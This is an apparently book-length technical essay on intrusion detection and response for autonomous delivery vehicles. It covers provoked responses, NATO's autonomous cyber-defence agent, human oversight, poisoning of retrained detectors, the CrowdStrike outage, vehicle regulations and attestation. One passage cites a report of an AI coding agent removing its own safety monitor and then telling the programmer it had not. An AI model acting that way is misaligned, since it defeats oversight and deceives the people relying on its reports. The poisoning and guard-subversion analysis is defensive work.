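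The simulations also measured only collisions with the vehicle ahead. The proof requires the detector to catch every attack in time, but neither of its two steps depends on how often the detector wrongly flags harmless traffic. Both steps would work equally well for a detector that always raised an alarm, because the car would never drive off and so would never hit anyone. The proof also assumes that an alarm stays on once raised. If the delivery vehicle's detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless decisions, the vehicle would make an emergency stop after an average of 100 seconds of driving and would then remain stopped.

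The design could still be useful if the guard braked hard only when a separate sensor showed an obstacle close ahead, and otherwise slowed down and increased the gap. This would also leave more room if the detector raised the alarm late.

### When the response does the harm

If the guard stops the delivery vehicle whenever it detects an intrusion, an attacker can stop the vehicle by getting detected, without controlling its brakes. Hossain and Moriano found it hard to make harmless messages look hostile, but an attacker who wants an alarm can send hostile ones. Because the alarm is then correct, a more accurate detector does not solve the problem, and a more sensitive one makes it worse.

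The Jeep's brake controller turned off collision prevention when it received contradictory messages, so anyone able to send such messages could disable collision prevention.

Hamad and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit predictable responses, so their program randomly changes the benefit weights by up to 20% after a response succeeds. This made no difference in the scenario with the fooled camera, where the program kept choosing the safe mode because its benefit was much higher than the next option's. Unpredictable braking would be a questionable improvement anyway, because drivers and pedestrians also have to predict what the vehicle will do.

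Limiting the damage each response can do seems more promising. The limits below are suggestions for the delivery vehicle.

| Response | Worst effect if an attacker provokes it | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record | New entries overwrite evidence of an earlier attack | Reserve space for the first minutes of each incident |
| Notify | Analysts overlook the real attack among hundreds of alarms | Combine repeated alarms into one report |
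| Ignore a sensor | The vehicle relies on the sensor that the attacker has falsified | Slow down, and ignore only one sensor at a time |
| Isolate a component | The vehicle loses its modem or a safety function | Never isolate brakes or steering while moving, and reconnect after a set time |
| Restore software | Repeated restarts keep a controller out of service | Restart only when parked, and allow few restarts a day |
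| Enter a safe state | The vehicle stops in a dangerous place, or the whole fleet stops at once | Brake gently if the road is clear, avoid marked places, and require approval to stop many vehicles |

An attacker who knows the limits on the guard's response can plan around them. If the guard reconnects the modem after ten minutes, for example, an intruder can wait until then. Engineers therefore have to weigh the damage a real attack could do under a limited response against the damage an unlimited response could do if someone triggered it deliberately.

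### NATO's cyber-defence agent

So far, the guard has chosen one response at a time. Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group designed software that would plan and carry out a series of responses on a military vehicle, drone or ship cut off from its base. Kott, Théron and colleagues (2018) describe the design, which they revised in September 2019, in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*. An agent here is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal.

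The agent has five main functions. The first is sensing and world state identification, in which it gathers data and works out what is happening, for instance that an unknown program on the delivery vehicle's driving computer is searching the bus for the brake controller. In planning and action selection, it produces several possible plans and chooses one that fits its goals and limits, adding precautions where necessary. Through collaboration and negotiation, it can consult other agents or its command centre. During action execution, it carries out the plan and adjusts it if a step fails. Finally, in learning and knowledge improvement, it uses the results to choose better next time. If there is no time to plan, the agent can fall back on simple rules that link a condition to an action. It is also supposed to hide from malware and defend itself.

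Kott and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might break the computer it is defending, disable important software or destroy data. They argue that on a battlefield this risk has to be weighed against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. A delivery company would weigh it differently, since parking the vehicle usually does little harm.

One example in the design resembles the ladder of responses above. Malware enters a parked military vehicle through maintenance equipment and starts searching its network. Agents on different subsystems record the activity, send one another warnings and alert the command centre. The agent on the radio system then blocks changes to its settings, and finally the agents isolate their subsystems and start recovery. But the vehicle stays in camp throughout, so isolating its subsystems endangers no one.

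### Twenty-eight seconds of Blue-17

*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019, sometimes dated 2018) describes a better-known scenario. An agent called Blue-17 protects a military device, such as an Android phone. Malware called Red-35 gets in after 0.1 seconds, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity 0.1 seconds later. It requests instructions from its command node but gets no reply because the enemy is disrupting communications. After 3 seconds it contacts two neighbouring agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23, and also gets no reply. At 12 seconds it acts alone, moving Red-35 into a decoy environment where the malware can do no harm and Blue-17 can monitor it.

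At 23 seconds, a reply from Blue-23 arrives with an invalid digital signature. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 has been compromised, disables it, and installs a fresh copy of itself on Blue-23's device. The story ends after 28.3 seconds.

The scenario is fictional, and De Lucia and colleagues say that its times only illustrate the order of events. It still shows where such a design could go wrong. Blue-17 first isolates the malware instead of deleting it, which is fairly cautious. Disabling Blue-23 is much harder to justify. The invalid signature shows that something is wrong with the message, but someone without Blue-23's key could have sent it in Blue-23's name. An enemy might therefore trick Blue-17 into disabling a healthy agent, which is another case of a provoked response. Kott and colleagues also say that an agent may take destructive actions only on its own computer, yet they reprint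 the scenario, in which Blue-17 disables an agent on another device.

De Lucia and colleagues write that a fully autonomous agent must be highly confident before it acts, and that an agent with low or moderate confidence could wait for a human analyst. In the story, Blue-17 acts because nobody answers, although it is not confident that it has identified Red-35 correctly. If an agent accepts weaker evidence when nobody answers, an enemy can exploit this by jamming the link. When the delivery vehicle loses contact, its guard should slow it down or return it to the depot, but should not accept weaker evidence for a drastic response. The guard also can't wait as long as Blue-17 did, because the vehicle could travel 120 metres in 12 seconds.

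Prototypes have done much less than Blue-17. Kott and colleagues wrote in 2019 that, to their knowledge, no agent with these capabilities existed. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes a later prototype, AICAproto21, built from open-source software. It took a defensive action when its developers signaled an attack to it. This shows that the parts can work together, but gives little evidence that the agent would choose well against an unfamiliar attack on a moving machine. The QCar's file restoration and the Secure Sentinel's blocking of camera commands were tested on real machines, but engineers had chosen both responses in advance.

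### Whether a person should intervene

Kott argues that a person who intervenes while the agent is working is unlikely to improve the outcome, and compares the situation to riding in a self-driving car. If a pedestrian suddenly appears in the road, a passenger who rarely drives any more is probably less alert and less capable than the car, and should leave the controls alone. Kott thinks the case against intervention is even stronger in cyber defence, where events move too fast and there is too much data for a person to follow. Medam agrees about timing, and says that alerting an operator is not viable when a car has 100 milliseconds to deal with a message.

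Kott would have people influence the agent at other times. Before it goes into service, they would set its goals, choose its training data and test it. Afterwards, they would watch how it behaves and adjust its goals and limits. Kott also wants a clear procedure for passing control between the agent and a remote centre, so that the two do not work against each other.

The argument is convincing for decisions that take a second or less, although Kott supports it with an analogy and no measurements. It is weaker for slow decisions. When the Secure Sentinel raised a false alarm about the backup control station, a person's veto prevented any harm. The NATO design itself requires that a human controller be able to direct and modify the agent's actions when circumstances permit.

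Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, keep a person involved throughout. Their system, RAIL, calculates a risk score from three warning signs, each between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3c)(1 − 0.4t)(1 − 0.3l)

Here c measures how far the vehicle's actual turn differs from the planned one, t how soon it might collide, and l how unusual the laser scanner's readings are. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give a risk of about 0.45. When the risk exceeds 0.3, RAIL selects a safeguard, such as a speed limit or extra braking, and blends it with the driving software's command. If the software commands acceleration at 1 m/s², the safeguard commands braking at 3 m/s², and each has equal weight, the vehicle brakes at 1 m/s². A person can override the result at any time, and RAIL learns from these corrections.

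With these weights, laser readings alone can raise the risk to only 0.3, however extreme they are, so RAIL reacts only if another sign also rises a little. Blending the driving software's commands with the safeguard's can also cause a collision. If one steers left around a parked car and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it.

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in a driving simulator and compared it with earlier methods that also learn from human corrections. The table gives results for RAIL and the best of those methods, HAIM-DRL.

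| Share of attacked runs | RAIL, false control commands | HAIM-DRL, false control commands | RAIL, false laser readings | HAIM-DRL, false laser readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person took over | 37% | 74% | 3% | 17% |
| The vehicle crashed or left the road | 34% | 65% | 11% | 20% |

RAIL clearly did better, although a third of the runs with false commands still ended badly. The simulated attacker changed the commands before they reached RAIL's safeguards, so RAIL could correct them. An intruder on the delivery vehicle's bus could change them after they passed the safeguards, and RAIL would then have to detect the effect on the vehicle's motion and compensate for it.

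The simulations also show that too much caution hurts performance. When Wasif and colleagues removed the penalty that discourages RAIL from using its safeguards, the share of ordinary runs completed successfully fell from 85% to 74%, and average speed from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h.

These results show that a system can need less human help under attack, but they don't refute Kott, because Wasif and colleagues did not compare runs with and without a person able to intervene. RAIL also relies on someone who is watching and can take over immediately, and the delivery vehicle may not have such a person.

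For the delivery vehicle, it makes sense to divide decisions by how urgent they are and how easy they are to reverse. The guard should slow down, ignore a sensor or brake without human approval. A person should approve anything that can wait, such as reinstalling a controller's software, stopping the whole fleet or letting a stopped vehicle drive again. If nobody responds, the vehicle should stay in the mildest state that is safe where it is, and the request should remain open.

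## Retraining and updating the guard across a fleet

A detector that works well in its first month may work badly a year later because the vehicle and its surroundings change while the model stays the same. Engineers can correct for this drift by retraining the model, but an attacker may then be able to influence what it learns, and the operator could accidentally break the guard with any update.

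### Why a detector ages

Software updates cause the most abrupt changes. Suppose the manufacturer reprograms the delivery vehicle's wheel-speed controller to send a message every 11 milliseconds instead of every 10. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 milliseconds, the new gap is five standard deviations above the old average, and a timing detector will flag nearly every message. A modern vehicle can have up to 100 controllers, according to Althunayyan and colleagues, and new software for any of them could have a similar effect. A repair could too, because a replacement brake controller may send the usual messages at slightly different voltages, and a detector that recognises controllers by their waveform could flag it as an intruder's device.

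New routes and seasons also change what is normal. In a hilly district, the motor works harder at the same speed. On snow, the wheels may turn faster than the vehicle moves, and a detector trained on data from May to September has had no examples of this.

Drift often causes false alarms, which people notice, but it can also make the detector miss intrusions without anyone realizing. For example, if an update makes a message type obsolete but that type stays on the detector's list of permitted messages, an intruder can send such messages without triggering an alarm.

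The operator can look for drift without knowing which observations are attacks. Suppose 1% of the detector's scores were above 0.8 when engineers calibrated it, and 5% are this week. If the rise began on one vehicle right after a repair, the repair is a likely cause. If it began on every vehicle after a software release, the operator should confirm that the release was genuine before training the detector to accept its effects.

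### The maintenance cycle

In a fleet of, say, a hundred delivery vehicles, each retraining cycle begins with collecting recordings. At 2,000 messages a second and 16 bytes per message, each vehicle records about 0.9 GB in a working day, which it can upload over the depot's Wi-Fi at night. To save space, it could keep only the minutes around each alarm and a random sample, because recordings of alarms alone would not show what ordinary driving now looks like.

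Before retraining, the operator screens out recordings it has reason to distrust, such as those from a vehicle under investigation. It can also train only on recordings at least 30 days old, so that if it discovers an intrusion within that time, it can remove the traces before training. But this keeps the model a month behind, so it would not learn from the first snow until much of the winter was over.

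Next, analysts label the alarms as true or false. The labels are needed because dropping every flagged recording from the training data would leave the new model without examples of snow, so it would flag snow again, while keeping them all could train it to accept an attack. If each vehicle meets the earlier target of one false alarm in 30 working days, the fleet raises about three a day, few enough for an analyst to check each one.

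Engineers should retrain on old and new recordings together, because a model that learns only from recent data can lose what it learned before, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. In June 2026 comments to a UN working group on AI in vehicles, Canada proposed adding catastrophic forgetting to a list of AI risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that summarises documents on vehicle regulation.

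The engineers then run the old and new models on the same recordings, including recordings from recent days that neither model has seen and of every attack the team has staged. They should compare the results attack by attack. If the old model caught 95 of 100 staged attacks and the new one catches 96, the four it misses may all be attacks that the old one caught.

A new model can first run in the background, with its alarms only logged, and then take over on five vehicles. In six working days, those five should raise about one false alarm in total at the target rate, or about ten if the new model is ten times worse. If false alarms are independent and the operator goes back to the old model after four or more, the operator will catch a tenfold increase 99% of the time and reject a good model only 2% of the time. But the operator will catch a doubling only 14% of the time, so has to keep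 counting false alarms as more vehicles get the model. Across the whole fleet, a doubling would mean about 40 false alarms in six days instead of 20, which the operator would easily notice.

Each vehicle should store the previous model locally so that the operator can roll back an update. That model also has to be compatible with the software on the other controllers. A model built for wheel-speed messages every 10 milliseconds won't work once the controller sends them every 11, so the operator should record which software versions each model works with.

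### Frozen models, learning on the machine and central retraining

The operator could also leave the model frozen. It then behaves as it did in testing, and no attacker can influence it through new training data, but it gradually becomes outdated. A frozen model suits checks based on things that seldom change, such as how hard the vehicle can brake.

At the other extreme, each machine can keep training its own model, which lets it adapt within hours without a network connection. Kott and colleagues wanted NATO's cyber-defence agent to learn this way, because enemy malware changes quickly and jamming may prevent a command centre from updating the agent. This reasoning is sound for a military drone that is out of contact, but much weaker for a vehicle that can be updated when it returns to its depot every night.

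The main drawback of letting each vehicle's model keep learning is that a hundred vehicles would soon be running a hundred different models, none of them tested in its current form. GlobalAutoRegs records that continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the whole fleet, came up as an open regulatory issue at a UN working party more than five years ago. According to a more recent document summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, models in regulated automotive safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again and release under UN Regulation No. 156 on vehicle software updates.

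Central retraining is slower, but it gives every vehicle the same model and engineers time to test it. It is the better choice for the delivery fleet, perhaps with small adjustments on each vehicle for things like tyre wear. Even these adjustments need limits, because an intruder may be able to exploit them.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Suppose the guard compares the delivery vehicle's wheel speed with the speed from its satellite receiver. The usual difference changes as the tyres wear, so the detector keeps a running average and updates it every evening:

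new average = old average + 0.1 × (today's difference − old average)

The detector raises an alarm when the error in the wheel-speed readings is more than 0.5 m/s from its average. An intruder who has reprogrammed the wheel-speed controller wants its readings to be wrong by 2 m/s. Introducing the whole error at once would trigger an alarm. But if the intruder keeps the error 0.4 m/s above the current average, there is no alarm, and the average rises by 0.04 m/s each working day. After 40 working days the average has reached 1.6 m/s, and the detector accepts an error of 2 m/s as normal.

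A frozen detector would never have accepted more than 0.5 m/s. A simple fix is to limit how far the average can move from the value the engineers approved. Tyre wear accounts for about 0.2 m/s at full speed, so a limit of 0.2 m/s allows for wear and restricts the intruder to 0.7 m/s.

Attackers can poison central retraining too. One hijacked vehicle in a fleet of a hundred supplies only 1% of the data, but it may supply nearly all the examples of a rare event. If an intruder repeatedly opens its cargo door away from scheduled stops, which the other 99 vehicles almost never do, the retrained model may learn that this is normal. An intruder in the control centre can poison the retraining more easily by labelling the alarms about the attack as false.

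The operator could refuse to train on a new behaviour until it has appeared on several vehicles at more than one depot or matches a work order. It should also keep a staged cargo-door attack among its tests, so that a poisoned model fails the comparison with the old one. The test protects only against attacks somebody thought to stage. A hand-written rule about the door gives firmer protection, because poisoned training data cannot change it.

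### Sharing model changes instead of recordings

In federated learning, the recordings never leave the vehicles. A server sends every vehicle the current model, each vehicle trains it on its own data, and each sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The server adds the average change to the shared model and starts the next round:

w_new = w_old + (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_n) / n

Here w stands for the parameters, Δ_1 for the change from the first vehicle, and n for the number of vehicles. The method protects privacy and saves bandwidth. Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder has 47,425 parameters, so at four bytes each, a vehicle would upload about 190 kB per round instead of 0.9 GB of recordings a day.

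Din and Ali (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Federated AI Framework for Smart Vehicle Cybersecurity*, tested a federated detector on small Jetson Nano computers with simulated traffic and radio links. They report an F1 score of 0.97, decisions in under 50 milliseconds and about 14% extra processor load. They also report 89% robustness against evasion, in which an attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. That figure is not evidence of how well the system resists vehicles that send poisoned model updates.

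To see why compromised vehicles are a problem, suppose that for one parameter, honest vehicles send changes spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, with an average of 0.01, and each compromised vehicle sends −1. The table compares four ways of combining the changes from a hundred vehicles.

| Method | Change with 5 compromised vehicles | Change with 55 compromised vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.041 | −0.55 |
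| Limit each change to ±0.02, then average | 0.0085 | −0.0065 |
| Drop the ten highest and ten lowest, then average | 0.0095 | −0.56 |
| Take the median (middle value) | 0.0095 | −1 |

If a fleet of 100 vehicles retrains a shared guard by taking a plain average of their updates, five compromised vehicles can reverse what the other 95 have learned. Robust averaging almost eliminates this effect by dropping extreme updates, taking the median, or limiting the size of each update. The first two methods fail when most vehicles are compromised, which could happen in a fleet of identical vehicles because they share the same flaws. Limiting the size of each update would then slow the harm but not prevent it.

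A more careful attacker would send changes within the range of honest ones, and none of these methods would remove them. Honest vehicles may correct the damage in later rounds if their own data contradict it, but in the cargo-door case they have almost no such data.

Robust averaging can also remove useful information. If only five vehicles have driven in snow, their changes may look as unusual as those from five hijacked vehicles. The server would then discard the changes, and the vehicles driving in snow would keep raising false alarms.

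Screening has a similar conflict with privacy. A server can compare the size and direction of each vehicle's change with the rest and hold back any that stand out. But Din and Ali's design includes secure aggregation, which normally reveals only the combined change to the server. This stops the server from extracting private information from a single vehicle's change, but also makes a poisoned change much harder to find. The server can still test the combined model on staged attacks before releasing it.

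An operator that owns all its vehicles can collect their recordings directly, so it has little reason to accept these difficulties. Federated learning makes more sense for a group of competing operators, or for a manufacturer whose customers do not want to share their data.

### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

An operator can also disable its own guards without an attacker. The security company CrowdStrike did this on its customers' computers. Its Falcon software watches for intrusions. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

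At the time, CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the software, which included the learned models, went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike also sent out small files describing newly observed attack behaviour, which did not go through these stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code.

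CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an error in a February 2024 software release. That release introduced a new type of attack description with 21 fields, but the program that checked activity against the description received only 20 values. The tests missed this because every test description had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. Four descriptions released in March and April also had the wildcard and worked normally.

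On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more descriptions, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The company's checking tool passed it because the tool was also written for 21 values. On customers' computers, the list had fewer than 21 values, so the program tried to read past its end and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. Ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of Falcon installations on Windows were online.

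CrowdStrike has since added a check that the list is long enough before the program reads from it, and has added tests that put a specific value in every field. It now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period after each, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

### Lessons for a fleet of vehicles

The faulty CrowdStrike file contained hand-written rules, and the learned models played no part in the crash. The delivery vehicle's operator should therefore use staged releases for anything that changes how the guard behaves, including thresholds, signatures and lists of permitted messages. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

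The checking tool failed because it was built on the same wrong assumption the designers had made. For the delivery fleet, a better final test is to load each new file on a parked vehicle with the same hardware and software as the rest, then replay normal traffic and staged attacks.

A crash in the guard should not crash the driving software. A separate computer that only listens to the bus meets this requirement, but a guard inside the driving computer may not. If the guard fails repeatedly after an update, a simple timer circuit could load the previous version from local storage, so that a technician doesn't have to visit each vehicle.

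The operator also has to decide what a vehicle does while its guard is not working. If every vehicle stopped immediately, a bad update could block streets across the city. If they all carried on as normal, an intruder would have a reason to crash the guard. Driving slowly to the next safe stopping place is a reasonable compromise, and installing updates only at the depot would make guard failures on the road rarer.

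Staged release also takes time, which is a drawback when an attack is already spreading. The operator might send an urgent signature to every vehicle after a short test but have it only record alarms at first. This would prevent needless braking but not software crashes. CrowdStrike's file was an update for gathering data on possible attacks, and it still crashed the computers.

### UN Regulation No. 155

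Many countries legally require the monitoring part of this work for road vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity conditions a vehicle type must meet for approval. It covers passenger and goods vehicles, trailers, motorcycles and similar light vehicles if they have at least one electronic controller.

The manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity from development until the last vehicle of the type is out of use. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must monitor for attacks, detect and respond to them, and check whether its existing protections still work against new threats. This monitoring must be continual, include vehicles already on the road, and be able to find attacks in vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy.

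Each vehicle type needs measures to detect and prevent attacks and to preserve evidence for analysis. At least once a year, the manufacturer reports the results of its monitoring to the approval authority. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate.

The regulation is much less specific about how well a detector must perform. It sets no maximum false alarm rate or miss rate, and its only deadline for dealing with threats is "a reasonable timeframe". It requires measures against flooding where the risk is relevant, but states only that detection of malicious messages on an internal network, such as the CAN bus, "should be considered". The regulation does not mention machine learning, so a manufacturer could comply with hand-written rules and central analysis of logs.

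It is unclear whether a retrained detector needs a new approval. Manufacturers must notify the authority of any modification that affects a vehicle type's cybersecurity performance, and the authority decides whether to assess it again. A retrained detector could easily count as such a modification, which would be burdensome for a manufacturer that retrains every month. The carmakers' association OICA has supported requiring approval under Regulation No. 156 for new versions of AI software that matter for type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities instead assess how a manufacturer handles data, testing and changes to its models. This would avoid re-approval of each model update (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The UN group on AI in vehicles has yet to finish its reference document, which is expected by June 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs'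 *AI informal group status report to WP.29*.

Another gap concerns companies like the delivery operator, because the regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer. Britain pointed out in April 2026 that a hacked operator could send unauthorised requests to automated vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It proposed that manufacturers identify this risk and tell operators what minimum security they expect.

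### Rules for driverless vehicles, drones and robots

A separate UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, would require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment, according to UN News (2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July 2026. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December. China also published a mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its guidance, which is voluntary.

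According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation No. 185 covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. Neither it nor No. 155 applies to drones or walking robots. In the European Union, many of these fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It exempts products certified under aviation safety law. Under the act as adopted, manufacturers must start reporting actively exploited flaws in September 2026, but the main security requirements apply only from December 2027. Like the two regulations, the act does not require a learned detector. A company that buys a robot like the Unitree G1 before December 2027 may have to negotiate commitments on monitoring and updates in the purchase contract.

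## Protecting the guard from being subverted

An intruder who expects a guard on the delivery vehicle has good reason to attack it first, and Kott expects hostile software to give high priority to finding and disabling a defensive agent. An intruder can disable a badly placed guard, and may even be able to turn it against the machine it protects. No design rules this out completely, but engineers can make it much harder and limit the damage.

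### Four ways a guard can fail

The simplest way to subvert the guard is to switch it off. If the detector is an ordinary program on the driving computer, an intruder with full control of that computer can stop it before sending forged brake commands. The control centre then receives no alarms, and it cannot distinguish this from normal operation unless the guard also reports regularly when nothing is wrong.

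An intruder can instead leave the guard running and feed it false observations. If the guard gets its wheel speeds from the driving computer, a hijacked driving computer can send it false ones. The guard's software is still intact, but its reports are wrong because its inputs are false. Poisoning the training data has a similar effect but works more slowly.

An intruder can also falsify the guard's reports when the detector is working correctly. Suppose the detector flags the forged commands, but the intruder controls the program that sends the reports and makes it send "normal" every second. That program can sign messages on the guard's behalf, so the control centre receives a false report with a valid signature.

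The most serious failure is an intruder using the guard's powers against the machine. This is worse than a deliberately triggered false alarm, because a guard responding to a false alarm still follows its own rules, such as braking gently on a clear road. An intruder who controls the guard's software can ignore those rules unless something outside the guard enforces them.

| Failure | Example on the delivery vehicle | What the control centre receives | Most useful defence |
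|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | The intruder stops the detector program | Nothing | A watchdog outside the guard |
| Fed false observations | The driving computer passes on invented speeds | Honest reports of a normal drive | A sensor wired directly to the guard |
| Made to report falsely | The reporting program hides the detector's alarms | False reports with valid signatures | Separate recordings to compare with the reports |
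| Powers used against the machine | The intruder brakes hard in traffic through the guard | Possibly nothing until the crash | A limit in the brake controller |

### Why protective software attracts attacks

A detector has to read whatever an attacker sends, including messages designed to exploit errors in the program that reads them. The code that unpacks messages of varying length is usually more dangerous than the neural network that receives the results. An error in reading a list caused the CrowdStrike outage, even without an attacker. The network is safer because an autoencoder multiplies and adds a fixed number of values, whatever they are, so strange input normally only produces a strange score.

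Protective software has high privileges. The guard needs permission to read other programs' memory and to isolate components. A flaw in the program that plays the vehicle's warning sounds may give an intruder control of the loudspeaker, while the same kind of flaw in the guard may give access to everything. The guard also receives new signatures and models more often than the brake controller receives new software, and an intruder can try to misuse each of these updates.

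Attacks on security software are an old problem on ordinary computers. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* cites 2007 research in warning that malware can disable a device's antivirus program or deceive it with false information. Kott and colleagues assume that enemy malware will likewise try to find and destroy NATO's defensive agents.

The military approach relies partly on hiding. In the story of Blue-17, the agent splits its messages into small pieces, mixes them with ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The address of its command node keeps changing according to an algorithm that every agent has, so an enemy who captures one agent can presumably work out the next address. Hiding would help a delivery fleet even less, because an attacker can buy or steal a vehicle of the same model and study its guard at leisure. Hiding also conflicts with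 the regular reports that reveal when someone has switched a guard off.

### Keeping the guard out of reach

*Features and Operation* requires the defensive agent to run outside the operating system it protects, separated from it by hardware, so an intruder who controls the operating system can't simply stop the agent. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes a case without such a separation, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An AI agent on a coding job was able to reach its own monitor, removed it, and then told the programmer that it had not.

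The article overstates its case in claiming that malware will be unable to detect the agent or any of its actions. Malware can detect that its connection has been blocked and infer that the agent is present. A guard that runs outside the operating system can still make false observations, because it has to interpret memory that the intruder can write to. If the guard shares a processor and power supply with the driving computer, an intruder who can restart one may restart both.

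A guard on a separate computer that listens to the bus is harder for an intruder to reach, especially if that computer cannot transmit. An ordinary CAN interface transmits, if only to acknowledge messages. If software can turn transmission off, an intruder may be able to turn it on again. Leaving the transmit wire unconnected is safer because software cannot reconnect it. A malicious message might still exploit a flaw in the guard and make it report falsely, but the intruder could not use the guard to send commands on the bus.

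A guard that cannot transmit also cannot brake the vehicle. Engineers could add one wire that carries only a request to slow down, and have the brake controller limit the resulting deceleration to 2 m/s². At worst, an intruder could use that wire to bring the vehicle to a gentle stop in a bad place. But gentle braking may not stop the vehicle in time if an intruder is steering it towards someone. Restricting the guard's privileges also does little to prevent spying, since a subverted guard that can only read camera footage can still leak it.

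The listening guard also has to deliver its reports. If they pass through the driving computer, an intruder there can discard them. Signatures reveal a changed report but not a missing one, so the guard should number its reports.

### Checking which software is running

Kott and colleagues say that each agent should have a hardware root of trust that cannot change, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a chip that records which software a device loads. Before each program starts, the device calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the program, and the chip adds it to a running record:

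R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(program))

R is the value in one of the chip's registers, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it directly, so an intruder who loads an altered detector cannot restore the genuine value afterwards. Changing one byte of any program, or the order in which the programs load, changes the final value.

For attestation, the control centre sends the vehicle a random number. The chip signs that number together with the register's value, using a key that never leaves the chip, and the control centre compares the value with the one it expects. Because the number is new each time, an intruder cannot reuse an earlier answer.

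The main limit, as Kott and colleagues point out, is that a TPM measures software only when the device starts. Suppose the delivery vehicle starts at 8:00, and at 11:00 an intruder exploits a flaw in the guard's message-reading code and changes the program in memory. At 15:00 attestation still returns the expected value with a genuine signature, because that value describes what the guard loaded at 8:00. Restarting the guard at midday would remove an intruder that exists only in memory, but the flaw would remain.

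Kott and colleagues therefore call for new ways to check each component while it runs. For instance, a second device could recalculate the hash of the guard's code every few minutes. The check has to run on a separate device because a compromised guard can falsify its own. But a hash is useful only for things that should stay the same, and a detector's running sum and window of recent messages change constantly. An intruder who kept resetting the sum to zero could stop the detector from raising an alarm without changing its code.

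With a learned detector, the measurement should also include the model's parameters and the alarm threshold. Otherwise an intruder could raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, restart the guard, and still pass attestation because every program is intact. The need to check these values is another reason to retrain centrally. When the whole fleet runs one centrally trained model, the check is easy because there is only one correct measurement. If each vehicle keeps training its own model, the correct measurement differs between vehicles and changes every day, so the control centre can hardly distinguish learning from tampering.

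### Signed updates and keys that have to last

The guard checks signed updates with the maker's public key, which is stored in the root of trust. A signature shows who released an update but not whether the update is good. It also doesn't protect against someone who steals the signing key or a dishonest employee who is allowed to use it.

An attacker could also install an old version of the guard that has a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. The vehicle could refuse every version older than the one it is running, but then the operator could not roll back a bad update. A workable compromise is to allow a rollback only to the immediately preceding version, and only until the operator withdraws that version.

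All of this assumes that nobody can forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

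Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same move. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency gave special attention to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because owners may be unable to update them after purchase. Keenan Skelly, the head of the security firm Divergent Labs, told the same publication that organisations will have to replace such devices because they can't patch them. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

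It is unclear whether the weaknesses affect any algorithm that vehicle makers use to sign software. If they do, an attacker who could forge the maker's signature could install their own guard, and the root of trust would accept it. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, whereas a forged signature is useful only while some device still accepts it. But a vehicle bought in 2026 with its signature algorithm fixed in hardware will accept that algorithm until 2038 if it stays in service for 12 years. The operator cannot repair the root of trust, because it is made unchangeable to keep intruders from altering it.

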